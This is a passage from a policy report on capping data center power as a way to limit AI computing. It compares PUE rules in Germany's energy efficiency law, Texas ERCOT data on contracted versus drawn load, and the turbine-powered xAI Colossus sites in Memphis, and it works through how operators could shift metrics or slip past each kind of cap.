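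| Share of the rated IT load in use | IT power | Overhead | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0 MW | 16.0 MW | 1.20 |
| 80% | 64.0 MW | 14.4 MW | 1.23 |
| 50% | 40.0 MW | 12.0 MW | 1.30 |
| 32% | 25.6 MW | 10.6 MW | 1.41 |

Under the ministry's draft, this hall would comply because its design PUE is 1.23, even if it ran at 32% of capacity with a measured PUE of 1.41. It would comply with the 2023 act only at full capacity.

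Bitkom's *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), the German digital industry association's comment on the draft, argues on behalf of operators that some sites that must stay available at all times rarely exceed 50% utilization in normal operation, because they hold so much capacity in reserve. According to Bitkom, colocation sites often take five years or more to reach good utilization, if they ever do, and those with industrial customers usually take longer. Bitkom wanted relief for older sites too, with the full limit applying only from 60% utilization and a looser one below that. It also asked for separate limits by availability class, the standard's grading of how well a site must withstand failures.

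The German Datacenter Association liked the principle but asked how the ministry had arrived at 80%, since the draft gave no technical derivation. Both associations asked how an operator would prove that it had "planned and built" a site to a given PUE. They suggested that outside experts compare the finished building with the approved plans, and check again as the operator adds servers. Bitkom also asked whether the operator could rely on the design PUE straight away or had to look at the measured PUE first.

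Bitkom also wanted the law to make clear that utilization means the use of installed IT capacity, not the share of floor space rented out. If the law measured floor space, a fully rented hall whose servers run at 40% would count as fully utilized, even though its cooling would be running far below the load its designers assumed.

#### AlgorithmWatch's objection

The human rights organization AlgorithmWatch opposed the change. Its submission to the ministry, *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (Bothe, 2026), questions the 80% assumption, citing an analysis of Dutch data centers whose average utilization was only 32%. With design PUE, an operator could neglect how its cooling behaves at low load. The cooling equipment could run at full power even when the halls needed little cooling, and customers would pay for the electricity.

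Bothe accepts that landlords do not control utilization but argues that they do control how the cooling responds to it, for instance by building the cooling in modules. If the fixed overhead of the hall in the table came from four equal modules, each able to serve 20 MW of computing, the operator could switch off two of them at 32% load. The fixed overhead would fall from 8 MW to 4 MW and the PUE from 1.41 to 1.26, which would meet a limit of 1.3 but not one of 1.2. Operators can therefore do a good deal about low load, as Bothe argues, but they are right that a strict limit is still much harder to meet in a building that is filling slowly.

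Bothe also estimates that loosening the limit for new sites from 1.2 to 1.3 would add 4.8 to 8 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of megawatt-hours) to German demand in 2037. The estimate is based on the federal grid regulator's forecast that data centers will use 78 to 116 TWh that year, up from about 21 TWh in 2025. Raising the ratio from 1.2 to 1.3 increases that growth of 57 to 95 TWh by about 8%, assuming that new sites operate at the limit and the amount of computing stays the same.

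Elsewhere in the submission, Bothe argues that the grid connection is the main limit on a data center, so worse cooling leaves less power for computing. A worse PUE raises electricity use where power is plentiful and reduces computing where a site cap binds, but the two effects cannot both occur in full at one site. Under a binding cap, an increase in PUE from 1.2 to 1.3 reduces computing by about 8%.

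#### What the cabinet decided

The bill that the cabinet approved in June dropped design PUE and restored the limit of 1.2 for new sites, but it would give their operators four years from opening to reach 1.2 as a lasting annual average, instead of the two years in the 2023 act. A data center that opened in July 2026 would have until July 2030. The bill kept the looser limits for older sites, 1.6 from July 2027 and 1.4 from July 2030.

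Bitkom (2026) responded that the rules had become worse while the ministries negotiated them and were no longer practicable. Four years is shorter than the five or more that the association says many colocation sites need. Gleiss Lutz also says that operators will still have difficulty with annual averages, which depend on their tenants, and that a figure tied to the building's design would have been more stable. In late October, observers expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November.

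An authority deciding whether to permit a data center can only use its design PUE, because a building that has not opened has no measured PUE. Once the site is running, measured PUE suits a cap better, because the design figure is a poor guide to how much of the site's power goes to computers. At 32% load, the hall in the example draws 36.2 MW. Dividing that by its design PUE of 1.23 gives 29.5 MW of computing, 15% more than the true 25.6 MW.

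### Ways to shift the ratio

An operator can change its PUE without changing how much computing it does, and sometimes without saving any energy. It benefits from counting more equipment as IT under a limit on PUE, and from counting less under a cap on IT power. How equipment is classified makes no difference under a cap measured at the site's meter.

#### Fans, pumps and power conversion

Fans inside a server are powered through the server, so their energy counts as IT in all three categories. Suppose a site uses 125 MW, of which 100 MW goes to the servers, including 8 MW for their fans. Its PUE is 1.25. If the operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling whose pumps draw 3 MW, and everything else stays the same, site power falls to 120 MW. If the pumps are outside the racks on their own supply, IT power is 92 MW and the PUE rises to 1.30, although the site uses less electricity for the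 same computing. If the pumps are inside the racks and use the racks' supply, IT power is 95 MW and the PUE is 1.26.

Under an IT cap, the operator would prefer to have the pumps counted outside the IT load, because this frees 3 MW for servers. A country with both an IT cap and a PUE limit would therefore give operators opposing incentives, if both rules used the same meters.

Where a site converts power to direct current also affects its PUE. Losses from converters inside each rack count as IT power. If an operator instead converts the current for a whole hall at once and measures IT energy after the converters, the losses count as overhead. With losses of 5 MW, a site with 125 MW in total and 100 MW of IT would then report 95 MW of IT, and its PUE would rise from 1.25 to 1.32, although the chips and their work would be unchanged.

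Operators sometimes put pumps and fans on the same UPS as the servers so that cooling continues during a power failure. Category 1 takes the IT reading at the UPS, so the reading includes this equipment unless operators meter it separately and subtract it.

#### Load

An operator can lower its PUE by wasting electricity, because fixed overhead is a smaller share of total power at high load. The hall in the earlier example has a PUE of 1.30 with 40 MW of computing. If the operator ran another 20 MW of useless calculations, the PUE would improve to 1.23 while site power rose from 52 MW to 74 MW. The reverse is more likely in practice, when a tenant replaces old servers with efficient ones and makes the landlord's PUE worse. A cap on site power avoids this problem because useless computing would use up the operator's allowance.

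#### Climate and water

Cooling takes less electricity where the air outside is cold, so if a treaty gave every country the same limit on site power, those with cold climates would get more computing from it. A country with a PUE of 1.1 could use 18% more IT power than one with a PUE of 1.3. The European Commission has operators report cooling degree days, a measure of how far and for how long the local temperature exceeds 21 °C, which would let it compare sites in different climates.

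Bitkom warns that limits on PUE push operators toward evaporative cooling, which uses less power but much more water. A binding cap on site power would strengthen that incentive, because the operator could use the saved megawatts for more servers.

#### The yearly average and the summer peak

A site's yearly PUE can be well below its PUE in the hottest months. Suppose a site runs a steady 80 MW of computing, with 12 MW of overhead for ten months of the year and 30 MW for the two hottest. Its average overhead is 15 MW and its yearly PUE is 1.19, but in the two hottest months it draws 110 MW and its PUE is 1.38.

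A regulator who multiplied this site's computing load by its yearly PUE would expect the site to draw 95 MW, which is 15 MW less than it draws in July. If the site's peak were capped at 100 MW, the same PUE would give a computing limit of 84 MW, but in summer the site could run only about 73 MW. The operator could cut computing on hot days or install enough extra cooling equipment to handle the heat more efficiently. Converting a cap on the metered peak into computing power therefore requires the PUE from the peak hours, and the yearly PUE is suitable only for a cap on the yearly average.

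#### The boundary of the data center

The Commission's total includes fuel and other energy used for cooling, which an electricity meter does not measure. A site with a 100 MW electricity cap could use nearly all of it for computing if it bought chilled water from a neighboring plant that ran the chillers on its own connection.

Generators cause a larger distortion. If a cogeneration plant, which makes both electricity and useful heat, is inside the data center's boundary, the operator must count the fuel going in. If the plant is outside the boundary, the operator counts the electricity and heat coming out. Suppose the plant burns 250 MWh of gas in an hour to make 100 MWh of electricity, of which 80 MWh reaches the computers, and the site uses none of the heat. The PUE is 3.1 with the plant inside the boundary and 1.25 with it outside. Dividing the 100 MW of electricity by 3.1 would give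 an IT power of 32 MW, when the computers actually drew 80 MW.

A smaller exception in the Bundesregierung's bill works in the other direction, letting new sites leave out of the PUE calculation electricity for equipment that only upgrades waste heat, such as heat pumps that warm it for a district heating network. A site that draws 100 MW, with 80 MW for computing and 4 MW for heat pumps, would have a legal PUE of 1.20 instead of 1.25. The exception is sensible in a law also meant to promote heat reuse, but it makes the legal figure unsuitable for converting a meter reading to IT power, because the reading still includes the heat pumps.

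### A fixed conversion factor or the site's own

A law could limit computing power to 75 MW and have inspectors estimate it from the utility's meter. They would then need a PUE, either one value for all sites or a separate value for each site.

A fixed factor of 1.25 turns a 75 MW limit on IT power into a 93.75 MW cap on site power (75 × 1.25) for every site. Inspectors need only the utility's reading, and the operator gains nothing by moving pumps or meters. But the amount of computing allowed then varies with PUE. An operator with a PUE of 1.1 could run about 85 MW of computing, about 10 MW over the IT limit, while one with a PUE of 1.5 could run only 62.5 MW.

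The published European averages would slightly overstate such a factor, because the Commission weights each site's PUE by its total energy. If two sites use 100 MWh each, at PUEs of 1.1 and 1.5, their weighted average is 1.30. Their computers used 157.6 MWh of the 200 MWh total, so their combined PUE is 1.27. A regulator who applied 1.30 to the pair would underestimate the computing energy by about 2%, which is far less than the error from applying it to either site alone.

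A site-specific factor allows efficient and inefficient operators the same 75 MW of computing. However, the operator owns the meters used to calculate the factor and gains from reporting a high PUE. A site that draws 100 MW at a true PUE of 1.1 is running 91 MW of computing, but if its operator can get a PUE of 1.34 accepted, the estimate falls below 75 MW and the site appears to comply. Calculating a site's PUE also requires measuring its IT energy, and an inspector who trusts that measurement can use it directly and skip the conversion.

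A limit on computing would probably work best with a low default PUE and the option for an operator to prove a higher one. At a default of 1.1, a 75 MW IT cap would allow 82.5 MW at the utility's meter. An operator with a PUE of 1.3 would need 97.5 MW to use its full 75 MW of computing, so it would have good reason to install sealed meters and let an inspector read them. An operator with a PUE of 1.05 could stay on the default and run 78.6 MW of IT load, about 5% over the cap. The drafter could accept that excess or remove it by lowering the default to 1.

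Operators who chose to prove their ratio would have to measure at a point fixed by law. Category 1 suits this better than category 3. It counts some losses as computing, which makes the cap slightly stricter than its stated value. But an inspector has far fewer UPS outputs to seal than server inputs, and the operator has fewer places to hide a server between the meter and the grid.

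## Contracted power: what Texas data centers reserve and what they draw

An inspector can check a cap on contracted capacity without entering the building, because the data center's agreement with its utility states the megawatts. In Texas, where developers have asked for several hundred gigawatts, the state's main grid operator has compared how much power earlier data centers reserved with how much they used.

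### From request to contract

Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 Texas law, governs how large electricity users connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. The House committee's version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, covers customers who request a new or expanded connection that would bring the total load at a single site above 75 MW, or above a lower threshold if the state's Public Utility Commission decides one is necessary. COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide to the law, gives the same default and adds that the rules also cover anyone who takes over the request.

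The 75 MW threshold therefore applies to the power requested for the whole site, including cooling, before there is a meter to read. Because the test uses the total, a site with 60 MW that requests another 20 MW is covered. ERCOT classes loads of 75 MW and above as large and those from 25 to 74.9 MW as medium, so it treats a request for exactly 75 MW as large, even though the test covers only totals that "exceed" 75 MW. It collects forecasts for both classes, so a project just below the threshold still appears in its planning data.

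Requesting power is cheap. The committee's bill requires a study fee of at least $100,000, which is $100 per megawatt for a 1,000 MW project. The customer must also show that it controls the land and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The bill requires this disclosure because a developer that wants one data center may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first, and each request adds the full amount to the queue.

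Texas's interconnection queue reached about 474 GW in early August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Roughly 90% of it came from data centers, and the total was more than five times the grid's record peak (Data Center Frontier, *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*). Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the projects, which ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). A preliminary breakdown for 28 July from ERCOT's chief executive adds up to a higher total, about 498 GW (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*).

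Very little of this load is operating. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) divided a slightly smaller queue by stage.

| Stage in April 2026 | Load | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Requirements of section 9.5 of ERCOT's planning rules met | 22.0 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 GW | 1% |
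| Observed energized | 5.9 GW | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 GW | 100% |

The queue runs to 2033, so most of its projects are not due yet, and some of the others will be built late or at a smaller size. The 1% of the queue that is energized is therefore not a success rate. Even so, a country that capped data centers by requested megawatts would mostly be counting capacity that is not in operation.

"Contracted" implies a firmer commitment than "requested", but companies use it loosely too. Data Center Frontier reports that the utility AEP Texas had 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that complied with SB 6, 88% of them for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. In April only about 31 GW in the whole ERCOT queue had met the section 9.5 requirements, so AEP Texas must have been counting agreements with customers whose projects ERCOT had not finished reviewing. A cap on contracted capacity would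 have to specify whether capacity counts when the utility agreement is signed or when the grid operator later approves the project.

Galaxy's Helios campus is further along than most. Even there, the approved, leased and completed megawatts described earlier are not meter readings.

#### Batch Zero

ERCOT used to study large projects one at a time. In June 2026 the commission approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all qualifying projects together and decides how much power the grid can supply to each. Vegas describes the result as a yearly allocation for each project from 2028 to 2032.

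In the July breakdown, about 205 GW was eligible. Some 65 GW of that, in 150 projects, qualified as "base load", which here means projects whose earlier studies ERCOT accepts. Projects totaling another 114 GW would get whatever the new study allocates, and ERCOT had yet to classify 25 GW. Projects with no qualifying study totaled 274 GW. The base-load projects averaged 433 MW each, compared with about 900 MW for projects awaiting an allocation and about 870 MW for those with no qualifying study.

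The audit delayed the process. ERCOT missed its August deadline for classifying projects and issued conditional classifications on 3 September, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Data Center Frontier says that ERCOT expects the final transmission plan in fall 2027.

### Where the 49.8% comes from

ERCOT has known for some time that data centers draw less power than they request. In 2024 the state's utilities forecast 29,614 MW of data center growth by 2030, and a year later they forecast 77,965 MW. Much of the increase rested on letters in which a utility officer attests that a load is coming, even if the customer has not signed an agreement. Texas planning rules required ERCOT to accept these letters when it studied the need for new transmission lines.

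ERCOT responded with a discounted forecast, which Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) set out in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*. The forecast delayed every new large load by 180 days, because loads due from 2022 to 2024 had arrived about 220 days late on average. It reduced new data centers to 49.8% of the requested amount, the share that data centers due in those years had reached. It reduced loads supported only by an officer's letter to 55.4%, the share of load due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025.

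Under this method, a 1,000 MW data center with a signed contract counts as 498 MW. If it has only an officer's letter and both reductions apply, it counts as 276 MW (1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554). That may be too low, since a half-filled data center could have lowered both percentages. ERCOT counted an even smaller share, only 20% of the load in officers' letters, when it forecast the energy sales that pay its fees. Overestimating demand would have left its budget short.

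The 49.8% comes from a small sample. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, lists the data centers energized by February 2025, excluding those served by municipal utilities and cooperatives that have not opened to retail competition. ERCOT had approved 2,805 MW for them, and the highest draw it had observed was 1,397 MW. The ratio is 49.8%, so ERCOT almost certainly used this group. Butler's slide gives the "highest utilization" as 50.20%, presumably by mistake, since that is the share left unused (1 − 0.498).

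The 49.8% is therefore peak draw divided by approved capacity. People often mistake it for an average, but a group of data centers that peaks at half its approved capacity must average less than half. The figure also comes from one moment in early 2025, when ERCOT had only about 1,400 MW of data centers to observe, compared with 3,700 MW of cryptocurrency mines. Butler does not say whether the 1,397 MW is the group's highest combined draw or the sum of each site's own peak.

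ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) estimates how much approved large load is operating by adding up each site's maximum for the month, even if the sites peaked at different hours. It also gives the highest combined draw of all the sites at any one time, which was 3,801 MW in March 2025. If two sites each reach 100 MW, one at noon and the other at midnight, the first method gives 200 MW and the second might give 160 MW. The sum of contracts, which a national cap could limit, is closer to the first total, so it overstates what the grid has to supply at any moment.

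#### The change of method in 2026

ERCOT no longer bases its main forecast on the 49.8%. Its preliminary forecast of April 2026 put peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032, which "few stakeholders considered credible", according to ERCOT's monthly report for June (2026). In a notice that May, ERCOT (2026) described two ways to reduce the figure. It could apply a new realization rate, based on how many of the computing loads due by 1 March 2026 had energized, or count the large loads in Batch Zero. ERCOT and the commission's staff recommended the second method, using only base load, and the commission adopted it on 18 June.

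In 2025 ERCOT estimated how much of the power in a typical request is actually drawn, while its 2026 method identifies which requests are far enough along to plan for, so the change doesn't mean that newer data centers use more of what they reserve. The 2026 method is probably better for deciding where to build a power line, but the 2025 figure is still more useful for drafting a cap on contracts, because it compares reserved power with drawn power and the 2026 method has no equivalent.

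### Why 85% and 50% can both be right

A month after ERCOT's May notice, the consultancy E3 published *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centers and electricity rates. CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. It states that data centers typically have a load factor of 80–90%, compared with 30–40% for homes. Tyler Norris estimates from limited data that many data centers use about 50% of their capacity. These figures do not conflict, because load factor and utilization rate are different measures, as Norris's distinction earlier in this report shows.

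| Source | Power measured | Divided by | Result | Same ratio at the reference site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolacini and colleagues | Average | The site's own peak | 80–90% | 86% |
| Butler | Highest observed | Approved capacity | 49.8% | 70% (using contracted capacity) |
| Norris | Average | Capacity | About 50% | 60% of contracted capacity, 50% of connection capacity |

The first ratio multiplied by the second equals the third if all three describe the same sites and the same kind of capacity. At the reference site, 86% of 70% is 60%. If the Texas data centers in Butler's sample had E3's load factor, they would average 40–45% of approved capacity, a little below Norris's estimate. With the same load factor, an average of 50% would imply a peak of 56–63% of capacity.

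E3's report makes the two ratios easy to confuse. It uses the usual formula for load factor but illustrates it with a storm drain, dividing average rainfall by the most water the drain can hold. That maximum is the drain's capacity, and the heaviest rain of the year may fill only half of it. A reader who relied on this analogy would conclude that data centers use 80–90% of the grid capacity built for them, which the load factor alone cannot establish.

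Peaks are far below reserved capacity partly because data centers fill gradually. If a developer contracts for 300 MW and opens three halls a year apart, each peaking at 90 MW, the site's peak is 30% of its contract in the first year, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. ERCOT's figure dates from February 2025, when some of the sites in its sample had been due for three years and others for only a few months, so some of the missing load had probably yet to be added.

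Another reason is that operators reserve enough power for the hottest afternoon with every hall busy, and often add room for a tenant they hope to sign. Norris also mentions redundant equipment, maintenance and uneven workloads. An engineer who adds up nameplate ratings will ask for more power than the servers can use, since even a busy eight-chip server peaked at only 82% of its rating in the test described earlier.

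Fairly ordinary values for all three factors can produce ERCOT's result. If a site's equipment peaks at 82% of its rating, its operator keeps 10% of the capacity spare, and its halls are two-thirds full, the site peaks at 49% of what it reserved (0.82 × 0.90 × 0.67). Many other combinations would give the same result, so ERCOT's totals are not enough to identify the actual values.

If the gap between contracted and drawn power comes mostly from halls that are still filling, today's contract is a fair forecast of the draw in five years. If it comes mostly from oversizing, which does not go away, a cap on contracts would permanently overstate what these sites use. ERCOT could find out which reason dominates by following the same 2,805 MW of approved capacity for several years.

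### How price changes the contracted figure

Operators reserve too much power when the unused part costs them little. A growing number of utilities now charge for unused capacity. Bertolacini and colleagues count 25 utilities in 19 states with special rates for data centers, 18 of them approved in 2024 and 2025. Their example is GS-5, Dominion Energy's rate for large customers in Virginia. Under GS-5, a customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted distribution and transmission demand, even if it uses less.

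With a contract for 100 MW and a peak of 70 MW, the reference site would pay for 85 MW, which is 15 MW more than it ever draws. If it lowered the contract to 82.4 MW, the minimum would fall to its 70 MW peak (0.85 × 82.4). An operator that wants to avoid paying for unused demand will therefore keep its contract no more than about 18% above its expected peak. The data centers in ERCOT's sample had contracts for twice their peak.

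The same minimum makes it cheaper for an operator to use capacity it has already reserved. If the reference site kept its 100 MW contract, it could raise its peak from 70 to 85 MW without paying more in distribution and transmission demand charges. An operator that used this capacity to run another batch of low-value computing would pay for the extra energy, but no more for the wires that deliver it.

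Reducing a contract is also slow under GS-5. With 36 months' notice, a customer can give up 20% of its contracted capacity at no cost, or up to 50% if it finds another customer to take it over. These terms would make it harder for the reference site to comply with a 75 MW cap by signing a smaller contract, as it did in the earlier example. A 20% cut would leave it with 80 MW, so to reach 75 MW it would have to wait three years and also find a replacement customer, unless the law imposing the cap overrode the tariff.

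A customer that leaves altogether must pay an upfront exit fee equal to the minimum demand charges for a 14-year contract. Bertolacini and colleagues modeled the worst case, a 100 MW data center that signs a contract and never arrives. This would cost the rest of the system $415 million under Dominion's previous rates and $57 million under GS-5. The missing customer would cover the $358 million difference, or about $3.6 million for each megawatt it had reserved. The model assumes that nobody else ever uses the capacity, so the actual cost to the system would normally be lower.

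Texas relies on deposits. The committee's bill lets the commission require a security payment per megawatt, to be refunded in whole or in part as the customer's load grows or if the customer withdraws. The commission's proposed rule is less generous to customers that withdraw. They would forfeit 80% of what remains of the deposit after the utility covers its costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. On a $10 million deposit with $4 million of costs, the customer would get back $1.2 million.

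A customer that stays would get a full refund only after operating for five years at the contracted peak demand. Data centers like those in ERCOT's sample would not qualify, since together they peaked at half their approved capacity. A developer that took this rule seriously would request less power. One that had already signed might run its servers harder than necessary until the five years were up.

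Contracted capacity depends partly on the local price of reserving it. Under the 85% minimum bill, an operator that sized its contract to avoid paying for unused capacity would have a peak of at least 64 MW on a 75 MW contract. At the ratio of peak to contracted power in ERCOT's sample, the peak would be 37 MW. A treaty that capped contracts at 75 MW everywhere would therefore allow considerably more computing in places with strict tariffs, unless it also set a common minimum bill.

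### A 75 MW cap on contracts

Such a cap would bind a data center that opened last year with a contract for 100 MW and draws 35 MW at its peak. It would not bind a full data center that has a contract for 74 MW and draws all 74 MW at its peak, more than twice as much as the first.

That result is defensible if the cap is meant to protect the grid, because the utility has to keep 100 MW available for the first site and no other customer can have it. It is harder to defend if the cap is meant to limit AI computing, since the first operator has done less computing. But a regulator may care more about how much computing an operator could add before anyone can object, and in that case a contract is a better guide than last year's meter readings.

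#### Headroom under existing contracts

The reference site could add 30 MW to its peak under its present contract. At a PUE of 1.25 and about 1,800 watts per chip, that would power roughly 13,000 more GB200 chips. In February 2025, the data centers in Butler's sample could together have doubled their draw under their existing contracts.

This is tolerable if the cap applies to the full contracted amount, because that amount already includes the headroom. It becomes a serious gap if the law restricts only new contracts. Governments often exempt existing contracts to avoid paying compensation, so power draw could keep growing for years after a freeze on new ones.

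#### Reserving early

Announcing a freeze would also give companies a reason to contract for as much power as they could before it began. Texas already rewards early applicants to some extent. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that many base-load projects effectively keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them, while later applicants get only what the new study allocates. ERCOT has good reason to honor finished studies, but doing so gives companies that expect a cap a reason to apply early.

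A minimum bill discourages this, though perhaps not enough. At $3.6 million per megawatt, reserving 1,000 MW and never using it would cost about $3.6 billion, which would stop most speculators. But a large AI developer that otherwise expected to be shut out of the market might consider the price reasonable, especially if it could later pass the contract on. GS-5 lets a departing customer reduce or avoid its exit fee by finding a replacement, and SB 6 lets a successor take over a request. Under a cap, old contracts would become valuable. The simplest remedy is to count only contracts signed before the cap was first proposed, and the drafter would need to set that date before lobbying begins.

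#### Splitting the contract

Four affiliates of one company could each sign for 74 MW on neighboring plots, reserving 296 MW in total without any of them exceeding the limit. SB 6 adds up load at "a single site", so the outcome in Texas would depend on whether the utility and ERCOT accepted that there were four sites. The duty to disclose similar requests would help little, because it applies only to customers above the threshold and only to requests that are alternatives to each other, and these affiliates would intend to build all four. A cap would need to add together contracts under common ownership, as Florida's law against splitting partly does.

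At a colocation site, the utility contract names the landlord, so enforcing a cap on companies would require checking leases too. Utility contracts also do not cover power that the operator generates itself.

#### A document in someone else's files

A power contract still has advantages over the other definitions. It states an amount of power and a date, and an independent company keeps a copy. An operator can change a chip's power limit with a software command, or change the measured power by moving the meter to the other side of a UPS, but neither changes the contract. The contract also exists before the building does, so a regulator can refuse it before anyone has spent billions of dollars on servers.

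The utility and the operator have somewhat opposed interests in the contracted figure, at least where there is a minimum bill. A higher figure guarantees the utility more revenue and costs the operator more, so a false one would hurt one of them. This protection is limited, because a utility also earns money from a growing customer and may not want to report it. Inspectors would still need access to the files. The Texas bill lets ERCOT see the information utilities collect but keeps customer details from the public, and a foreign inspector would presumably have no more access than the public unless a treaty granted it.

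A contract sets how much power an operator reserves, so a law that caps contracted power would also have to forbid drawing more than that amount. Otherwise an operator could contract for 75 MW, draw 90 MW and accept any extra charge. The utility can easily check compliance because it has both the contract and the metered peak. The law must also deal with contracts in which the reserved amount rises over time. If an agreement provides 50 MW in 2028, 150 MW in 2030 and 300 MW in 2032, a cap applied only to the current year's amount would let the operator start building for 300 MW, and the government would have to stop the project partway through. Counting the largest amount in any year avoids this problem, but it would bind some sites years before they draw that much power.

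## Grid connection capacity: the Memphis data centers with their own turbines

Connection capacity, like contracted capacity, leaves out electricity from a company's own generators. The AI company xAI built two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, that relied on such generators from the start. A cap on connection capacity would have missed much of the computing at the first, Colossus 1, and nearly all of it at the second, Colossus 2.

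### Colossus 1

When Colossus 1 opened in July 2024, the grid could supply it with only 8 MW, according to Tom's Hardware. WREG reported that the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), planned to raise a nearby substation to 50 MW by August. By September the site had about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware cites an expert estimate that running them all takes 155 MW. That is plausible for the whole site, because 100,000 chips at 10.2 kW per eight-chip server have an installed IT rating of about 128 MW, and cooling and losses could account for the rest. Mobile gas generators supplied the power that the grid could not.

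The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in January that this supply was not yet online. According to MLGW (2025), it was online by 5 May, with 8 MW coming from the old substation and 142 MW from a new one. By then the site's computing had doubled, and on the same basis it would need about 310 MW. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports that the board authorized "up to 150 additional megawatts of firm power" in February 2026.

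xAI had meanwhile been running more than 30 gas turbines at the site without permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, which cites thermal images from April 2025. The county issued permits for 15 that July. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, an energy-data firm's account of the sites, counts 12 remaining in May 2026, with a combined nameplate rating of about 198 MW.

It is unclear how much grid power Colossus 1 now receives. Cleanview infers 300 MW from satellite images of a second substation. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites a newspaper report from August that MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW to both Memphis sites. Both figures could be right if the connection can carry 300 MW but the site was using only about half of that.

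### Colossus 2

xAI discussed between 260 MW and 1.1 GW of grid power for Colossus 2, but as of May 2025 it had not made a final request. In a notice that July, MLGW (2025) put its supply to the address at around 0.5 MW, under an ordinary service agreement, and said that it was not powering the supercomputer. Cleanview found no utility supply to the data center in May 2026 either.

The power came from a former power plant site that xAI had bought in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. xAI installed trailer-mounted gas turbines there and sent the electricity to Memphis over its own lines. Mississippi's environmental regulator counted 18 turbines at first and 27 by 18 December 2025, according to News From The States. *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, in Canary Media, reports that another 19 arrived between 25 March and 2 May 2026. Gaffney's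 *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports 69 turbines by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), part of the research group's database of large AI data centers, has the best estimates of the computing load. The estimates are based on satellite images, cooling equipment and SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. The filing gives 210 MW of "compute power" for the first 110,000 chips, 220 MW for the next 110,000 and over 400 MW for at least 220,000 more. Epoch takes "compute power" to mean power for the servers that hold the AI chips. Its own figures for IT power are about 14% higher at each stage, presumably to allow for network and storage equipment.

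For June 2026 this method gives 946 MW. Epoch also calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT load and the turbines about 900 MW. If each chip needs roughly 1,800 watts, as at Meta's site, 440,000 chips would need about 790 MW. The 946 MW estimate is therefore probably right to within a fifth, but it describes the site's capacity rather than its metered power.

In the table, "est." marks figures that come from images, chip counts or calculation. The other figures come from utilities and regulators, some of them through press reports. A dash means there is no count for that date. Total site power at Colossus 2 is 20–50% above IT load, the range Epoch AI uses for large AI sites. The last row for Colossus 1 assumes the site still has the chips it had in early 2025.

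| Site and date | Approved grid supply | Turbines installed | Turbines with air permits | Batteries | IT load (est.) | Total site power (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Sept. 2024 | 50 MW | Mobile generators | None | – | 128 MW | 155 MW |
| Colossus 1, May 2025 | 150 MW | Over 30 (est.) | None | 168 units, 324 MW (est.) | 255 MW | 310 MW |
| Colossus 1, May 2026 | 300 MW | 12, 198 MW (est.) | 15 | 119 units, 120 MW (est.) | 255 MW | 310 MW |
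| Colossus 2, Oct. 2025 | 0.5 MW | 18 | None | Present, size unknown | 239 MW | 287–359 MW |
| Colossus 2, Dec. 2025 | 0.5 MW | 27, 495 MW (est.) | None | – | 239 MW | 287–359 MW |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 0.5 MW | 27–46 | 41, none installed | – | 490 MW | 588–735 MW |
| Colossus 2, July 2026 | 0.5 MW | 69, 1,775 MW | 41 | 720 units (est.) | 946 MW | 1,135–1,419 MW |
| Colossus 2, Nov. 2026 | Over 100 MW | At most 69 | 41 | – | 946 MW | 1,135–1,419 MW |

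The estimates for Colossus 2 do not quite match. Its chips would have needed at least 588 MW in April 2026, but its turbines were rated at only 495 MW at the end of 2025. Either xAI connected some of the new turbines within days, or some of the chips were not yet running.

### What a cap on grid connections would have recorded

A 75 MW cap on connection capacity would not have applied to Colossus 1 until November 2024, two months after xAI had 100,000 chips there. It would not have applied to Colossus 2 until 20 August 2026, when the site already had an estimated 946 MW of IT load. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second among the AI data centers the group tracks.

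In its press release on the August approval, TVA (2026) listed a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" without naming the customer. Voltgrid News, citing the same newspaper report, identifies the customer as the SpaceX affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site.

If the cap applied to the company and added its two sites together, the gap would be smaller but still large.

| Date | Approved grid supply, both sites | IT load, both sites (est.) | IT load divided by grid supply |
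|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 50 MW | 128 MW | 2.6 |
| May 2025 | 150 MW | 255 MW | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | 150.5 MW | 494 MW | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 300.5 MW | 745 MW | 2.5 |
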